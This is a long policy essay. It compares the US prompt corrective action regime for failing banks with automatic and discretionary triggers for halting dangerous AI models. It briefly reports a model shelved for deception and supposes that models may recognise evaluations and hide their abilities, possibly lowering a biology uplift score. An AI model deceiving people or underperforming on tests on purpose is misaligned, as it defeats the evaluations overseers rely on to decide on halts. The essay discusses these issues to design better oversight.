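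When a bank fails, the least-cost rule requires the FDIC to choose the method that costs the insurance fund least and to document its comparison with the alternatives. Since 1995, the FDIC has generally been unable to rescue uninsured depositors if that would increase the fund's loss. Before the law, it usually arranged for another bank to take over all of a failed bank's deposits, so large depositors had little reason to care whether their bank was sound.

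Some members of Congress want to loosen this rule. Congress Docket (2025) describes a House bill that would let the FDIC accept a more expensive method, particularly one that avoided selling the failed bank to one of the very largest banks. A broader House bill, published by the House Rules Committee in July 2026, also has a section headed "Least Cost Exception".

The existing exception is for systemic risk, when a bank's failure could seriously damage the wider economy or financial system. As Benston and Kaufman described it in 1998, two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend it in writing. The Treasury secretary then decides, after consulting the president. Congress's audit office reviews the decision. The FDIC recovers any extra cost through a special charge on insured banks, which gives the rescued bank's competitors a reason to object.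 The exception lifts the limit on FDIC spending but not the deadlines for closing the bank.

Congress was less strict with the Federal Reserve, which can help keep a weak bank open by lending to it. A congressional study had found that 90 percent of the banks that received extended loans from the Federal Reserve in the late 1980s later failed. An early draft of the law made the Federal Reserve share in the losses when such a bank failed, but the final version cost it little more than some interest.

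### Mild steps first

Benston and Kaufman argued that supervisors are more likely to use a series of gradually harsher measures than a single severe one, and that banks are more likely to believe they will. Asking a bank for a plan when its capital ratio is 3.8 percent closes no branches and attracts little press coverage. An official can do it many times in a career, and if the bank recovers, nobody will complain that the request was unnecessary. Closing a bank is much harder to justify if the supervisor has taken no earlier action against it.

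The early steps also come while the problem is cheap to fix. To return to a leverage ratio of 4 percent, the hypothetical bank needs $2 million on 1 March, $12 million on 1 September, and about $21 million on 1 January. By January it has spent ten months under growing restrictions, and its supervisor has a record of which remedies failed.

Compulsory closure makes the supervisor's milder requests more persuasive. A supervisor who asks the owners to sell shares when capital is at 2.8 percent can point out that they will probably lose the bank at 2 percent, whatever either side prefers. Well-run banks also benefit, because the system gives them more freedom and less scrutiny. OpenAI's framework has fewer steps, with two thresholds and an instruction to halt development only at the upper one.

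These graduated stages work only if the bank's capital falls slowly enough. The capital restoration plan alone can take 105 days to submit and approve. A bank that loses most of its capital in a single quarter could pass through the milder stages before its supervisor had acted at any of them.

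## Did mandatory triggers end forbearance?

The 1991 law seems to have stopped supervisors from leaving banks open for years after the banks' own books showed they were insolvent. It did much less to prevent delay before that point, and in 2008 some supervisors helped weak thrifts report more capital than they had.

### Banks raised their capital in the 1990s

At the end of 1991, when Congress passed the law, 388 commercial banks with almost 11 percent of the industry's assets had capital low enough to put them in the three lowest categories. Two years later, only 48 banks had capital that low, and they held about 0.25 percent of the industry's assets. Over the same period, the industry's capital grew by more than $65 billion, or 28 percent.

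*Assessing the Impact of Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (Aggarwal and Jacques, 1998) tested whether the law caused this. The study followed 2,552 banks, each with at least $100 million in assets, from 1990 to 1993. It used 1991 as a baseline because the law did not yet exist for most of that year. In 1992 banks knew about the coming restrictions, which applied in 1993. For each year, the study compared banks in the lower categories with well-capitalised ones, allowing for size, profits and membership of a larger banking group. It also measured risk, because a bank that must hold more capital might buy riskier assets to keep up its profits.

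Weak banks raised capital faster after the law passed. Aggarwal and Jacques's estimates imply that an undercapitalised bank with capital of 3 percent of assets gained an extra 1.6 to 2 percentage points in 1992, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 points in 1991. These banks also became more cautious. The riskiness of their assets, measured by the official risk weights, rose 3.7 percentage points relative to that of well-capitalised banks in 1991 and fell by the same amount in 1993. When Aggarwal and Jacques measured risk by bad loans, though, most of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

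On this evidence, weak banks reduced their risk rather than gambling for resurrection. But they were already raising capital unusually fast in 1991, and other new capital rules took full effect at about the same time as the law. Aggarwal and Jacques warn that this makes it hard to isolate the law's effect.

The economy was recovering too. In *FDICIA After Five Years* (1997), Benston and Kaufman, who had inspired the law, gave it only part of the credit for the banks' recovery. Interest rates fell, property markets stopped falling, and the government finally paid to close the insolvent thrifts that had been hurting sound competitors. The average bank also looked healthier because the worst ones had disappeared. Large banking companies sold nearly $20 billion in new shares from 1991 to 1993, a third more than in the previous 15 years. The law gave them a reason to sell shares, but the recovery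 must have made buyers much easier to find.

Few banks were weak enough to be affected by the rules when they took effect. American Banker's *Upturn Made Plans for Early Intervention Irrelevant* recalls a prediction that the rules would affect 325 institutions with $230 billion in assets, but less than 1 percent of banks were in the three lowest categories.

### Supervisors kept the closing deadline but used little else

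Benston and Kaufman also collected early audits of how supervisors applied the law. The FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had not used its new tools at about a third of 43 undercapitalised banks between December 1992 and July 1994. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that supervisors had issued formal orders under the law to only eight of the 61 banks it reviewed that were undercapitalised at some point in 1993 or 1994. That is a low number for a system that was supposed to be mandatory, though some of the other banks may have been recovering or already under other orders.

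The same supervisors generally did close critically undercapitalised banks within 90 days, but they were least active where the law gave them the most choice. They often complained that the capital categories were too rigid and did not reflect what examiners knew. Yet from the end of 1992 to mid-1996, the two agencies in GAO's sample only twice used their power to treat an unsafe bank more harshly than its capital required.

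Critics thought the capital thresholds triggered action too late to be useful. Fewer than 20 percent of the institutions on the FDIC's problem list between 1992 and 1995 were undercapitalised. *History of the Eighties*, the proceedings of an FDIC symposium, reports that supervisors had usually restricted troubled banks in the 1980s before the later law would have required it. Benston and Kaufman replied that supervisors could raise the thresholds, but supervisors had left them unchanged by the time the law faced its first real crisis.

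### What happened in 2008

No American bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. Property prices then collapsed, and more than 300 banks failed by the end of 2010, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion. The fund went from holding about $52 billion at the end of 2007 to a deficit of nearly $21 billion two years later.

Congress ordered a review of prompt corrective action, and GAO published the results in *Bank Regulation* (2011). GAO found that 569 banks entered the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. The table shows their condition at the end of that period.

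| Outcome | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still open, but undercapitalised or on the FDIC's problem list | 223 |
| Dissolved with little or no loss to the fund | 46 |
| Open and no longer in trouble | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the fund money, although early closure was meant to prevent this. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, and the average was 28 percent, about twice the average from the years around the law's passage. The severity of the property crash must explain part of the difference.

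Another 25 banks failed without entering the lower categories, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After allowing for the banks' condition before they failed, GAO estimated that going through the categories reduced losses by 1 to 3 percent of assets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison group is weak because it is small, and its banks were generally larger and may have had more capital but less stable funding. The study therefore can't rule out a modest benefit, but it makes it unlikely that the system greatly reduced the cost of the banks that failed.

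Supervisors told GAO that Congress had not designed the system for such a sudden decline. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less, barely long enough to write a capital restoration plan and get it approved. Forty percent of the 270 banks skipped the first stage, so supervisors first acted under the law when those banks were already significantly or critically undercapitalised.

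But supervisors had known of trouble at most of these banks for much longer. Among 252 banks that failed from 2008 onwards, more than 80 percent had been on a supervisor's watch list, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Supervisors could have used their ordinary powers in that time but often did not. GAO examined 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 and found that half had received no enforcement action, formal or informal, until the last 180 days before failure. For banks that failed later, the share fell to about 22 percent, so supervisors acted sooner as the crisis went on.

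### What late closure cost

Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated how much the delay cost. They compared actual closures of 433 commercial banks between 2007 and 2014 with hypothetical earlier closures, using capital measures that reflect bad loans sooner. By those measures, the banks' capital ratios had fallen below 2 percent an average of 12 to 18 months before they closed. Closing the banks then could have saved as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the $49.8 billion that the closures cost.

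This is an upper estimate. Cole and White studied only banks that eventually closed, so their figure leaves out what it would have cost to close banks that looked just as bad and then recovered. The FDIC would also have had to find buyers for many more banks during a panic. Even with the full saving, more than $31 billion of the cost would have remained, so delay in closing banks explains at most about a third of it.

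The estimate also excludes savings institutions, the successors to the thrifts of the 1980s. Florida Atlantic University, where Cole teaches, says 77 of them closed in those years and puts the combined cost of bank and savings institution closures at $77.5 billion. That leaves $27.7 billion for the savings institutions, more than half the cost of the bank closures, even though far fewer savings institutions closed.

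### Why the trigger comes late

Capital is a late sign of trouble because a loss doesn't reduce a bank's capital until the bank records it. The hypothetical bank in the previous section could have avoided triggering the 90-day deadline by recording $10 million less in losses.

A bank's managers may sincerely expect its borrowers to recover, but they also know that each loss they record brings the bank closer to the restrictions. An AI developer similarly knows that an alarming test result could require it to halt a valuable model.

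GAO's data show how far the categories lagged behind the bad loans in 2008. The second and third columns give bad loans as a share of assets.

| Quarter | Banks that later failed | Healthy banks | Number of banks in the three lowest categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2006 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 7 |
| Late 2007 | 3.2% | 1.0% | 16 |
| Late 2008 | 8.7% | 2.2% | 102 |
| Mid-2009 | 11.3% | 3.0% | 164 |

By the end of 2007, banks that later failed already had three times as many bad loans as healthy banks, but only 16 banks nationwide had fallen into the lower categories.

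GAO also built a statistical model that combined capital with bad loans, earnings, easily sold assets, unstable deposits and the concentration of a bank's lending. GAO took most of these indicators from research on earlier failures rather than choosing them to fit the latest crisis. For early 2008, the model estimated an average chance of failing within a year of about 20 percent for banks that later failed without ever entering the lower categories, and about 3 percent for healthy banks.

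### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised until it failed in March 2023. Its borrowers were mostly paying on time, but the bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term government-backed bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog about regulation, described the bank's assets as a bond fund attached to a smaller loan book.

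SVB did not have to deduct most of these losses from its regulatory capital as long as it planned to keep the bonds until they matured. By the end of 2022, the losses were roughly as large as all its capital. The accounts of thrifts in the early 1980s had hidden losses on old mortgages in the same way. SVB's depositors were mostly businesses with balances far above the insurance limit. When they learned that the bank had sold bonds at a loss, they withdrew so much so quickly that SVB failed within two days, without passing through any of the lower categories.

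The Federal Reserve concluded in its April 2023 review that its supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable SVB was, and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. According to Federal Financial Analytics, a consultancy, the Federal Reserve explained that the supervisors held back partly because SVB's earnings were strong. Those earnings were weak evidence that SVB was safe, because it had taken a large risk on interest rates. The development loans of the 1980s had also looked very profitable until the borrowers defaulted.

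SVB failed partly because of ordinary forbearance, since supervisors knew of problems and did not insist on a remedy. The 1991 law was meant to compensate for such hesitation, but its mandatory steps never began because the ratio that triggers them still looked healthy.

### How IndyMac kept its category

Accounting rules hid the losses at SVB. At IndyMac, a California mortgage lender, a senior supervisor helped to misstate the capital, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Safety and Soundness* (2009). The report is an audit of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the agency that replaced the Bank Board in 1989.

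In May 2008 IndyMac's outside auditor, Ernst & Young, proposed corrections to the bank's accounts for the quarter that ended on 31 March. The corrections would have pushed its total risk-based capital ratio below 10 percent, the minimum for a well-capitalised bank. IndyMac would then have needed the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits.

On 9 May IndyMac's chief executive held a conference call with the bank's auditor, Ernst & Young, and the director of OTS's western region. The bank's parent company was putting in $50 million that day. The chief executive asked whether IndyMac could record some of the money as if it had arrived by 31 March, and the director agreed. IndyMac backdated $18 million, the amount it needed to get back above 10 percent. The director had not asked for documents to support the change, and Ernst & Young accepted it only because he had approved it.

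Six weeks later OTS gave IndyMac the worst possible examination rating. OTS closed the bank on 11 July, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $10.7 billion.

The $18 million did not cause that loss, and IndyMac was still far from the level at which the law would have required its closure. OTS's spokesman said the error amounted to "a piece of paper in a file", according to International Business Times' *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating*. He argued that IndyMac could have counted the money if its parent company had signed a valid promise to pay before 31 March. The parent had about $18.3 million in cash on that date, but it had signed no such promise, and its board had intended the money for the following quarter. The backdating also let IndyMac keep taking brokered deposits without asking permission from the FDIC, which would bear the loss if the bank failed. The inspector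 general thought OTS should have designated IndyMac a troubled institution as early as that same month, according to ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators*.

The Treasury Office of Inspector General found that five thrifts besides IndyMac had backdated capital in 2007 and 2008. In one case, OTS's senior deputy director told the regional office to have the thrift backdate its capital, even though regional staff had warned that it lacked the necessary documents. By February 2009 that thrift was critically undercapitalised. OTS staff told another thrift not to backdate its capital, but let the change stand when the thrift did it anyway. OTS discovered the other three cases only afterwards and made just one of those thrifts correct its accounts.

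An executive at one of the five told examiners that if the thrift reported being only adequately capitalised, it could lose access to brokered deposits and run out of cash. When falling below 10 percent triggers a fixed consequence, a bank just under the line has a strong reason to make its capital look slightly higher on paper, and a supervisor who fears causing a collapse has some reason to let it.

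The Bank Board had done something similar in the 1980s by changing its rules for every thrift. Under the 1991 law, OTS officials had to make private exceptions, which were easier to punish. The law requires the inspector general to review a failure that causes a large loss, so a review of IndyMac had already begun when the Securities and Exchange Commission found a record of the conference call in the auditor's papers. The record reached the inspector general because it might be relevant to that review. OTS put both officials on leave, and the regional director later retired. The required review did not prevent the backdating, but it helped expose it within months.

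### Rescues of large banks and their depositors

In 1997 Benston and Kaufman expected the government to use the systemic risk exception rarely, if at all, because so many officials had to approve it. The government invoked it for Citigroup in 2008, and for SVB and Signature Bank in 2023 so that the FDIC could repay all their depositors. Supervisors did close SVB, and its shareholders lost their investment. But the exception spared depositors the losses that would have given them a reason to avoid risky banks in future.

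The Treasury also bought shares in many large banks in 2008, which raised their capital ratios and kept them further from the lower capital categories. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks with too little capital were more likely than small ones to receive money or extra time. Politics sometimes affected small banks too, as the 11-month delay in closing AmTrust in 2009 showed.

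Benston and Kaufman had listed losses for uninsured depositors as one of the three main reasons the law was working. Ohlrogge (2025), in *Why Have Uninsured Depositors Become De Facto Insured?*, found that such losses were normal for many years before 2008 but have been rare since. He estimates that the change coincided with at least $45 billion in extra costs for the FDIC over 15 years, of which only $4 billion went to the uninsured depositors. Most rescues of uninsured depositors did not need the exception, because the FDIC can sell all of a failed bank's deposits to another bank if that is the cheapest offer. The government can therefore follow the letter of the 1991 law while depositors come to expect a rescue.

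### Failures that never happened

FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold more capital than the thresholds require so that they don't trigger the mandatory steps. If so, the law's main benefit is at banks that supervisors never had to restrict. A study of the 270 failures would not measure that benefit, because banks that raised capital to stay out of the lower categories are not among them.

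Supervisors described other benefits that are hard to measure. The law helps state officials close a bank when they are under heavy pressure to leave it open. The 90-day deadline also gives potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank's loans, which the FDIC says leads to higher bids.

Supervisors' informal warnings to banks have a similar defence. Dan Stipano, a senior lawyer at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, said that 95 percent of the corrections it wants happen smoothly and sometimes take no more than an examiner "whispering in the ear of a compliance officer" (InvestmentNews' *Biggest bounced check ever as bank failures cost U.S. $88B*). The economist Viral Acharya replied in the same article that informal methods also keep the public from seeing when supervisors do a poor job. GAO found that half of the early failures had received no enforcement action, even an informal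 one, until their last six months, which suggests that Stipano was too optimistic about banks in serious trouble.

Congress applied the law to every insured bank at once, so researchers have no group of similar American banks that escaped it. They must compare different years, or banks in different categories, and the economy or the banks' own condition may explain any difference they find. The law did not prevent large losses in 2008, but researchers can't tell how much larger the losses would have been under the rules of the 1980s. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Verner, 2026) still describes the effectiveness of bank supervision in general as hotly debated, with some critics complaining of forbearance and others complaining that supervisors restrict lending too much.

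I think the law probably did some good. Weak banks raised capital as it took effect, and supervisors in the 1990s mostly met the one deadline that left them little choice. I'm much less confident that the law changed how supervisors treated a bank that was visibly deteriorating but still had enough capital on its books.

### Earlier warnings

The obvious fix is to add a trigger that reacts sooner. When GAO surveyed 29 specialists from supervisory agencies, research and the banking industry, 23 wanted to change the system and none ranked leaving it alone among their top three options. The most popular options were to adjust the capital thresholds for each bank's risks, to raise all the thresholds, and to add another measure, such as the quality of a bank's loans. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) recommends using the ratio of a bank's bad loans to its capital and reserves, and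 Cole and White support the same kind of measure. India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, already considers loan quality and profits as well as capital. It says banks under its system are recovering, though it is assessing its own programme.

Earlier triggers would catch more healthy banks by mistake. GAO's model estimated an average 20 percent chance of failure within a year for some of the banks that later failed. About four in five banks with that estimate would survive the year. Closing all of them would be wasteful, but making them stop paying dividends or write a recovery plan might be justified.

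A new measure can also miss the next problem. A trigger based on bad loans would have helped in 2008 but would have done little about SVB, whose bonds were in no danger of default. Banks can also manipulate such a measure, for instance by lending a struggling borrower the money to make its payments. Using several measures would make manipulation harder but give banks and supervisors more to argue about.

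GAO recommended in 2011 that supervisors consider additional triggers, and the supervisors generally agreed. That December, a council of federal financial regulators sent Congress a report on changes that "could be considered", according to UNSW's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Reports to Congress on Prompt Corrective Action* (2011). Federal Financial Analytics lists the failure to add these triggers among the reasons supervisors did not intervene as SVB weakened. In July 2026, the ratios that define the five categories still measured only capital.

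## Should a halt be automatic or left to judgement?

An automatic trigger requires a set response when a measure reaches a given value, so it can fail if the measure misses the danger. A discretionary trigger lets someone weigh all the evidence at the time, but that person may not want to act. Bank supervisors followed the 1991 law most closely where it left them least choice, but the capital ratio used in that law did not reveal the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank.

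### What each kind of trigger does well

Lobbying is less effective against an automatic trigger. Local politicians won AmTrust another 11 months because officials in Washington could still stop the seizure. An official who has no power to grant an exception can truthfully say so when asked for one. Similarly, a safety manager at an AI developer could more easily resist pressure from a chief executive by pointing to a fixed rule. Lobbyists may try to change the rule instead, but that usually takes longer and attracts more attention than getting an exception.

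An automatic trigger also changes behaviour before anyone reaches it. Weak banks raised capital faster once they knew what would happen at each capital level, and Anthropic said that the prospect of ASL-3 pushed its engineers to build better filters. A company that expects to negotiate has less reason to prepare. But a fixed line also encourages people to manipulate the measurement, as IndyMac did when it backdated a capital contribution.

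Judgement is better than an automatic rule at dealing with unforeseen dangers. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for deception, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for its hacking skills, although neither company had a threshold that required it to. Judgement can also correct a misleading measurement. OpenAI questioned Astra's perfect score on a public hacking test, whereas under an automatic rule the score would have counted as it stood.

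*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* accepts that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. But it points out that outsiders can more easily notice a company weakening its standards if the company has stated how much risk it will tolerate.

### When forbearance is the better policy

Economic theory doesn't always favour prompt action. In *Forbearance and prompt corrective action* (working paper 2005, journal version 2007), Kocherlakota and Shim asked when a regulator should let failing banks continue.

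In the paper's model, banks lend depositors' money to entrepreneurs, whose projects grow over time. The entrepreneurs pledge collateral, such as a house, because a bank cannot easily seize anything else. If the collateral loses its value, an entrepreneur can keep the project and refuse to repay. The project is still just as useful to society, but the bank cannot collect the debt, so taxpayers have to compensate the depositors. The regulator can either stop projects early, which recovers some money, or let them continue.

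The best choice depends on how likely the fall in value seemed beforehand. Taxpayers will insure deposits only if, on average, they get back as much as they pay out. When collapses are rare, insurance premiums from good times cover the cost and the regulator never has to stop a useful project, but when collapses are common, the regulator has to stop some projects to make up the shortfall.

Suppose a project costs 1 and grows by 10 percent in each of two periods, to 1.21. In either period the collateral may become permanently worthless. Taxpayers then pay depositors 1, but if the collateral keeps its value they can collect up to 0.21 in premiums. Kocherlakota and Shim's formulas give these results for the invented project:

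| Chance of collapse in each period | Most that premiums can raise, on average | Average payout before recoveries | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.10 | Let every project continue |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.19 | Ignore a collapse in the first period; after one in the second, withdraw 22% of the original investment |
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.36 | After a collapse in the first period, withdraw 33% at once; after one in the second, withdraw all of it |

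The regulator prefers to withdraw money in the second period because stopping the project then sacrifices no future growth. It withdraws money earlier, after an early collapse, only when it can't recover enough by waiting.

Kocherlakota and Shim apply the argument to Japan, where property prices fell in the early 1990s and regulators guaranteed all bank deposits and avoided closing banks. Critics attacked both policies, but Kocherlakota and Shim argue that both may have been optimal from the standpoint of people deciding before the crash.

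The model leaves out moral hazard, the incentive that insolvent thrifts had to gamble at somebody else's expense. Shim's own 2004 model includes it by letting bankers secretly make less effort or conceal their returns. The best policy in that case is always to act promptly, although the regulator sometimes rescues a weak bank at random instead of closing it.

Kocherlakota and Shim's result is also less favourable to discretion than it first appears. The regulator follows a plan that everyone agreed to before the crisis, so the paper is about when a rule should allow forbearance. It favours forbearance after a shock that almost nobody expected. A developer that publishes a capability threshold is preparing for a danger it thinks a future model could pose, so it can hardly claim to be surprised when a model reaches that threshold. Nor can anyone compensate people who die in a pandemic the way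 taxpayers can compensate depositors.

### Two alarms in three could be false

A strict rule needs a good test, and even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 5 percent of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. For every 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
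| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not dangerous | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or 32 percent, are dangerous. The test clears most harmless models, but there are so many of them that its false alarms outnumber its correct ones.

Halting a flagged model may still be worthwhile. If a halt costs $10 billion, it pays for itself on average when a dangerous model would do more than about $31 billion in expected harm. But the rule would be hard to defend politically. The developers of the 95 harmless models could point to lost sales and disappointed customers, and so could the developers of the 45 dangerous ones, because nobody would see the disasters that the halts had prevented.

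The first three alarms have a 31 percent chance of all being false. If they were, opponents could point to three expensive mistakes and no clear success. The developer could then amend its own policy, or legislators could repeal the law.

Developers might abandon the rule after early false alarms, just as it was becoming useful. If the share of models that are dangerous rose from 5 to 30 percent as models became more capable, 79 percent of the same test's alarms would be correct. A poor early record is therefore weak evidence of how the rule would perform later.

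Mild first steps reduce the time lost to false alarms. If every flagged model had to stop for six months, the 95 harmless ones would lose 2,470 weeks between them. That loss would fall by 82 percent, to about 437 weeks, if the first alarm led to a two-week delay and a second test, as accurate as the first and independent of it, and only models flagged twice had to stop for six months. About 81 percent of the models flagged twice would be dangerous.

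The second test would wrongly clear 4 or 5 of the 45 dangerous models that the first had caught. It could easily clear more, since real tests share weaknesses. A model that recognises the first test and hides its abilities may do the same on the second. The second test should therefore use a different method, such as a laboratory study if the first was a set of written questions.

### Automatic triggers outside bank supervision

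In 1985, Congress tried to bind itself to reduce the federal deficit by passing the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set deficit limits that fell from $171.9 billion in fiscal 1986 to zero in 1991. If the projected deficit was too high, the president had to make automatic spending cuts, half of them in defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) quotes one of the law's authors, who said that the threat of cuts was meant to "force compromise and action" and that triggering them was never the objective.

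The first cut, of $11.7 billion, took full effect. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, explains that lawmakers accepted it largely because they knew its size when they passed the law. Later deficit limits required much larger cuts. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the trigger because it let an official of Congress compel the president to act. Congress repaired the trigger the next year, but also raised the deficit limit for 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion and for 1989 from $72 billion to $136 billion, and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993.

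The repaired trigger did not last long either. *Budget Sequesters* (Keith, 2004) reports that a $20 billion cut for 1988 was in force for about two months before a budget agreement replaced it. A later law reduced the $16.1 billion cut for 1990 to about $4.6 billion. In the three years with automatic cuts, the deficit exceeded its limit by an average of about $60 billion.

Congress also gamed the measurement. The size of a cut depended on an August estimate, so the government could temporarily improve the figures by moving spending outside the period or selling assets. A long-time adviser to Senator Phil Gramm told KERA News (2013) that officials had shifted funds and used emergency declarations to avoid cuts. Ernest Hollings, who co-sponsored the law, complained to the Los Angeles Times (1989) that politicians were using it "as a shield to hide behind".

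The law did produce at least one compromise of the kind its sponsors wanted, the agreement that replaced the 1988 cut. But Congress could rewrite the rule it had set to restrain itself, much as a developer can rewrite its own safety policy. The deficit also depended on the economy, which Congress could not control. In 1990 Congress switched to limits on its own spending and tax decisions, and KERA News credits the agreements of the early 1990s with helping to balance the budget. From fiscal 2000 onwards, however, Congress passed special laws to avoid cuts under these limits, according to Keith.

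China's stock market circuit breaker failed much faster. From January 2016, a 5 percent fall in a leading share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall stopped it for the day. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the system after four trading days. Investors who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell before trading stopped, so the circuit breaker may have sped up the falls it was meant to slow. The two limits were also too close together to give investors time to reconsider. A developer that expected a test to block its model could similarly rush to release the model before the test.

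At Credit Suisse, an automatic trigger missed a crisis and officials had to improvise. The Swiss bank had sold bonds that would be wiped out to absorb losses if its core capital ratio fell below 7 percent. A second trigger, called a viability event, depended on circumstances such as extraordinary government support, and IFR, a capital markets publication, described it as "malleable". *Credit Suisse and AT1s*, a commentary by the investment firm Polar Capital, puts the bank's capital ratio at 14.1 percent at the end of 2022, twice the automatic trigger. Less than three months later, the bank needed an emergency takeover. Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that many banks would cease to be viable before their capital reached such a trigger.

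On 19 March 2023 the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off the bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. FINMA (2023) explained that the government's support counted as a viability event. It also relied on an emergency ordinance, which the government had amended that day to authorise the order.

The Federal Administrative Court annulled the order in October 2025. Its *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) explains that the bank had still met its capital requirements and that the government had provided access to cash, not capital, so no viability event had occurred. The court also found that the ordinance violated the constitution. FINMA (2025) announced an appeal, which was still pending a year later, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). FINMA may still win, since the Federal Supreme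 Court had just sided with the government in a related case about bankers' bonuses and criticised the lower court for reading the law too narrowly.

Officials were able to act over a weekend because they did not wait for the capital ratio, but more than three years later they still did not know whether their order was legal. An official who used a vague emergency power to halt an AI model could expect a similar lawsuit. A law that gives officials discretion therefore needs clear conditions for its use.

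### A failing bank and a dangerous model

The bank comparison supports some parts of an automatic rule for AI better than others.

| | Failing bank | Dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | A capital ratio with a common legal definition | Thresholds and tests that differ between developers |
| Who judges | An outside supervisor with access to the accounts | Mostly the developer |
| Value when the trigger applies | Little or nothing left for the owners | Often the developer's most valuable model |
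| Effect of stopping | The owners usually lose the bank | The developer can resume later |
| Possible harm | Mostly financial losses, which an insurer can repay | Deaths or other harm that nobody can reverse |

The lack of a common measure is the best argument for judgement. If two companies use different tests, a fixed score can stop one and let the other release a more dangerous model. But if a developer interprets its own results, the decision is left to the party with the most to lose from a halt. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on whether they had a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and the median score was zero.

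The pressure to find an exception is also greater in AI than in banking. By the time a bank's capital falls to 2 percent of its assets, its shareholders have little left to protect. But a model may cross a threshold when it is the company's best product and the tool the company most wants to use to build its successor. The abilities that make the model dangerous can be the same ones customers would pay for.

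However, mistakenly halting a model usually does less damage to its developer than mistakenly closing a bank does to the bank's owners. The owners rarely get the bank back, while the developer can release the model later, though it may lose some sales to rivals. This is a reason to halt a model on weaker evidence than a supervisor would need to close a bank. Another is that the model could cause irreversible harm before the developer has proof that it is dangerous.

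### Measuring models in the same way

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed common minimum thresholds that companies could exceed but not go below. They concluded that a usable threshold was already possible for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

Their cyber proposal has several levels. A model reaches the first if it completes all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network at least some of the time. The testers must fix the number of attempts, the supporting software and the budget in advance. The budget is 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Higher levels cover finding unknown flaws without human help and breaking into well-defended targets.

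The first level would have applied to two companies in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. No model released before 2026 had completed it. Only OpenAI had a cyber threshold, but the common rule would have required both companies to strengthen their safeguards.

With only ten attempts, GPT-5.5's true success rate could be from about 3 to 56 percent. Anterola and colleagues require the bottom of this range to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky attempt. But with their method, a single success always puts it above zero, so one lucky attempt would still meet the requirement.

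That may be acceptable if the consequence is a short delay or an extra safeguard, since a model that has completed the attack once can evidently do it. A long halt could require the bottom of the range to be above, say, 10 percent. Mythos Preview would meet that standard, since its range starts at about 26 percent, but GPT-5.5 would not.

The fixed token budget makes test results comparable but can understate the danger. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails the test might therefore succeed for an attacker who uses more tokens.

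For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole process, remains difficult for current models and has been checked across the field. In Anthropic's trials, experts scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Both results were below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. It reported no margins of error, so these differences could be noise, and Opus 4.6 might have done worse because it recognised the test. An automatic trigger at 2 would therefore depend on imprecise evidence.

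A threshold defined in words can cause the opposite problem. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that "many models already" met its upper weapons threshold if read literally. It said the wording did not match the danger it had in mind, and revised the threshold the following month. An automatic rule based on the old wording would have applied to many models that Anthropic considered safe enough. The revision may have been sensible, but it also removed a reading that was inconvenient for Anthropic.

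Anterola and colleagues' threshold for AI research is simpler. A company crosses it if its models improve at five times the historical rate over at least three months. They calculate that Mythos Preview represented progress at 2.7 times the historical rate. Like OpenAI's own test for self-improvement, however, this one detects faster progress only after it has happened, and a company could lower its measured rate by releasing a model later.

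### A halt by default

A middle course is to start the halt automatically and use judgement to decide when it ends. Once measurements showed that a model had reached the threshold, the developer would have to stop specified activities, such as releasing the model or using it widely inside the company. The developer could resume them only after someone who does not profit from the model had found in writing that the danger was absent or the safeguards were sufficient.

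Inaction kept insolvent thrifts open in the 1980s, but under this arrangement it would keep the model halted, so the developer would have a reason to produce good evidence quickly. If OpenAI's first suspicion about Astra had started a default halt covering its largest training run, somebody outside the company would have had to approve the restart.

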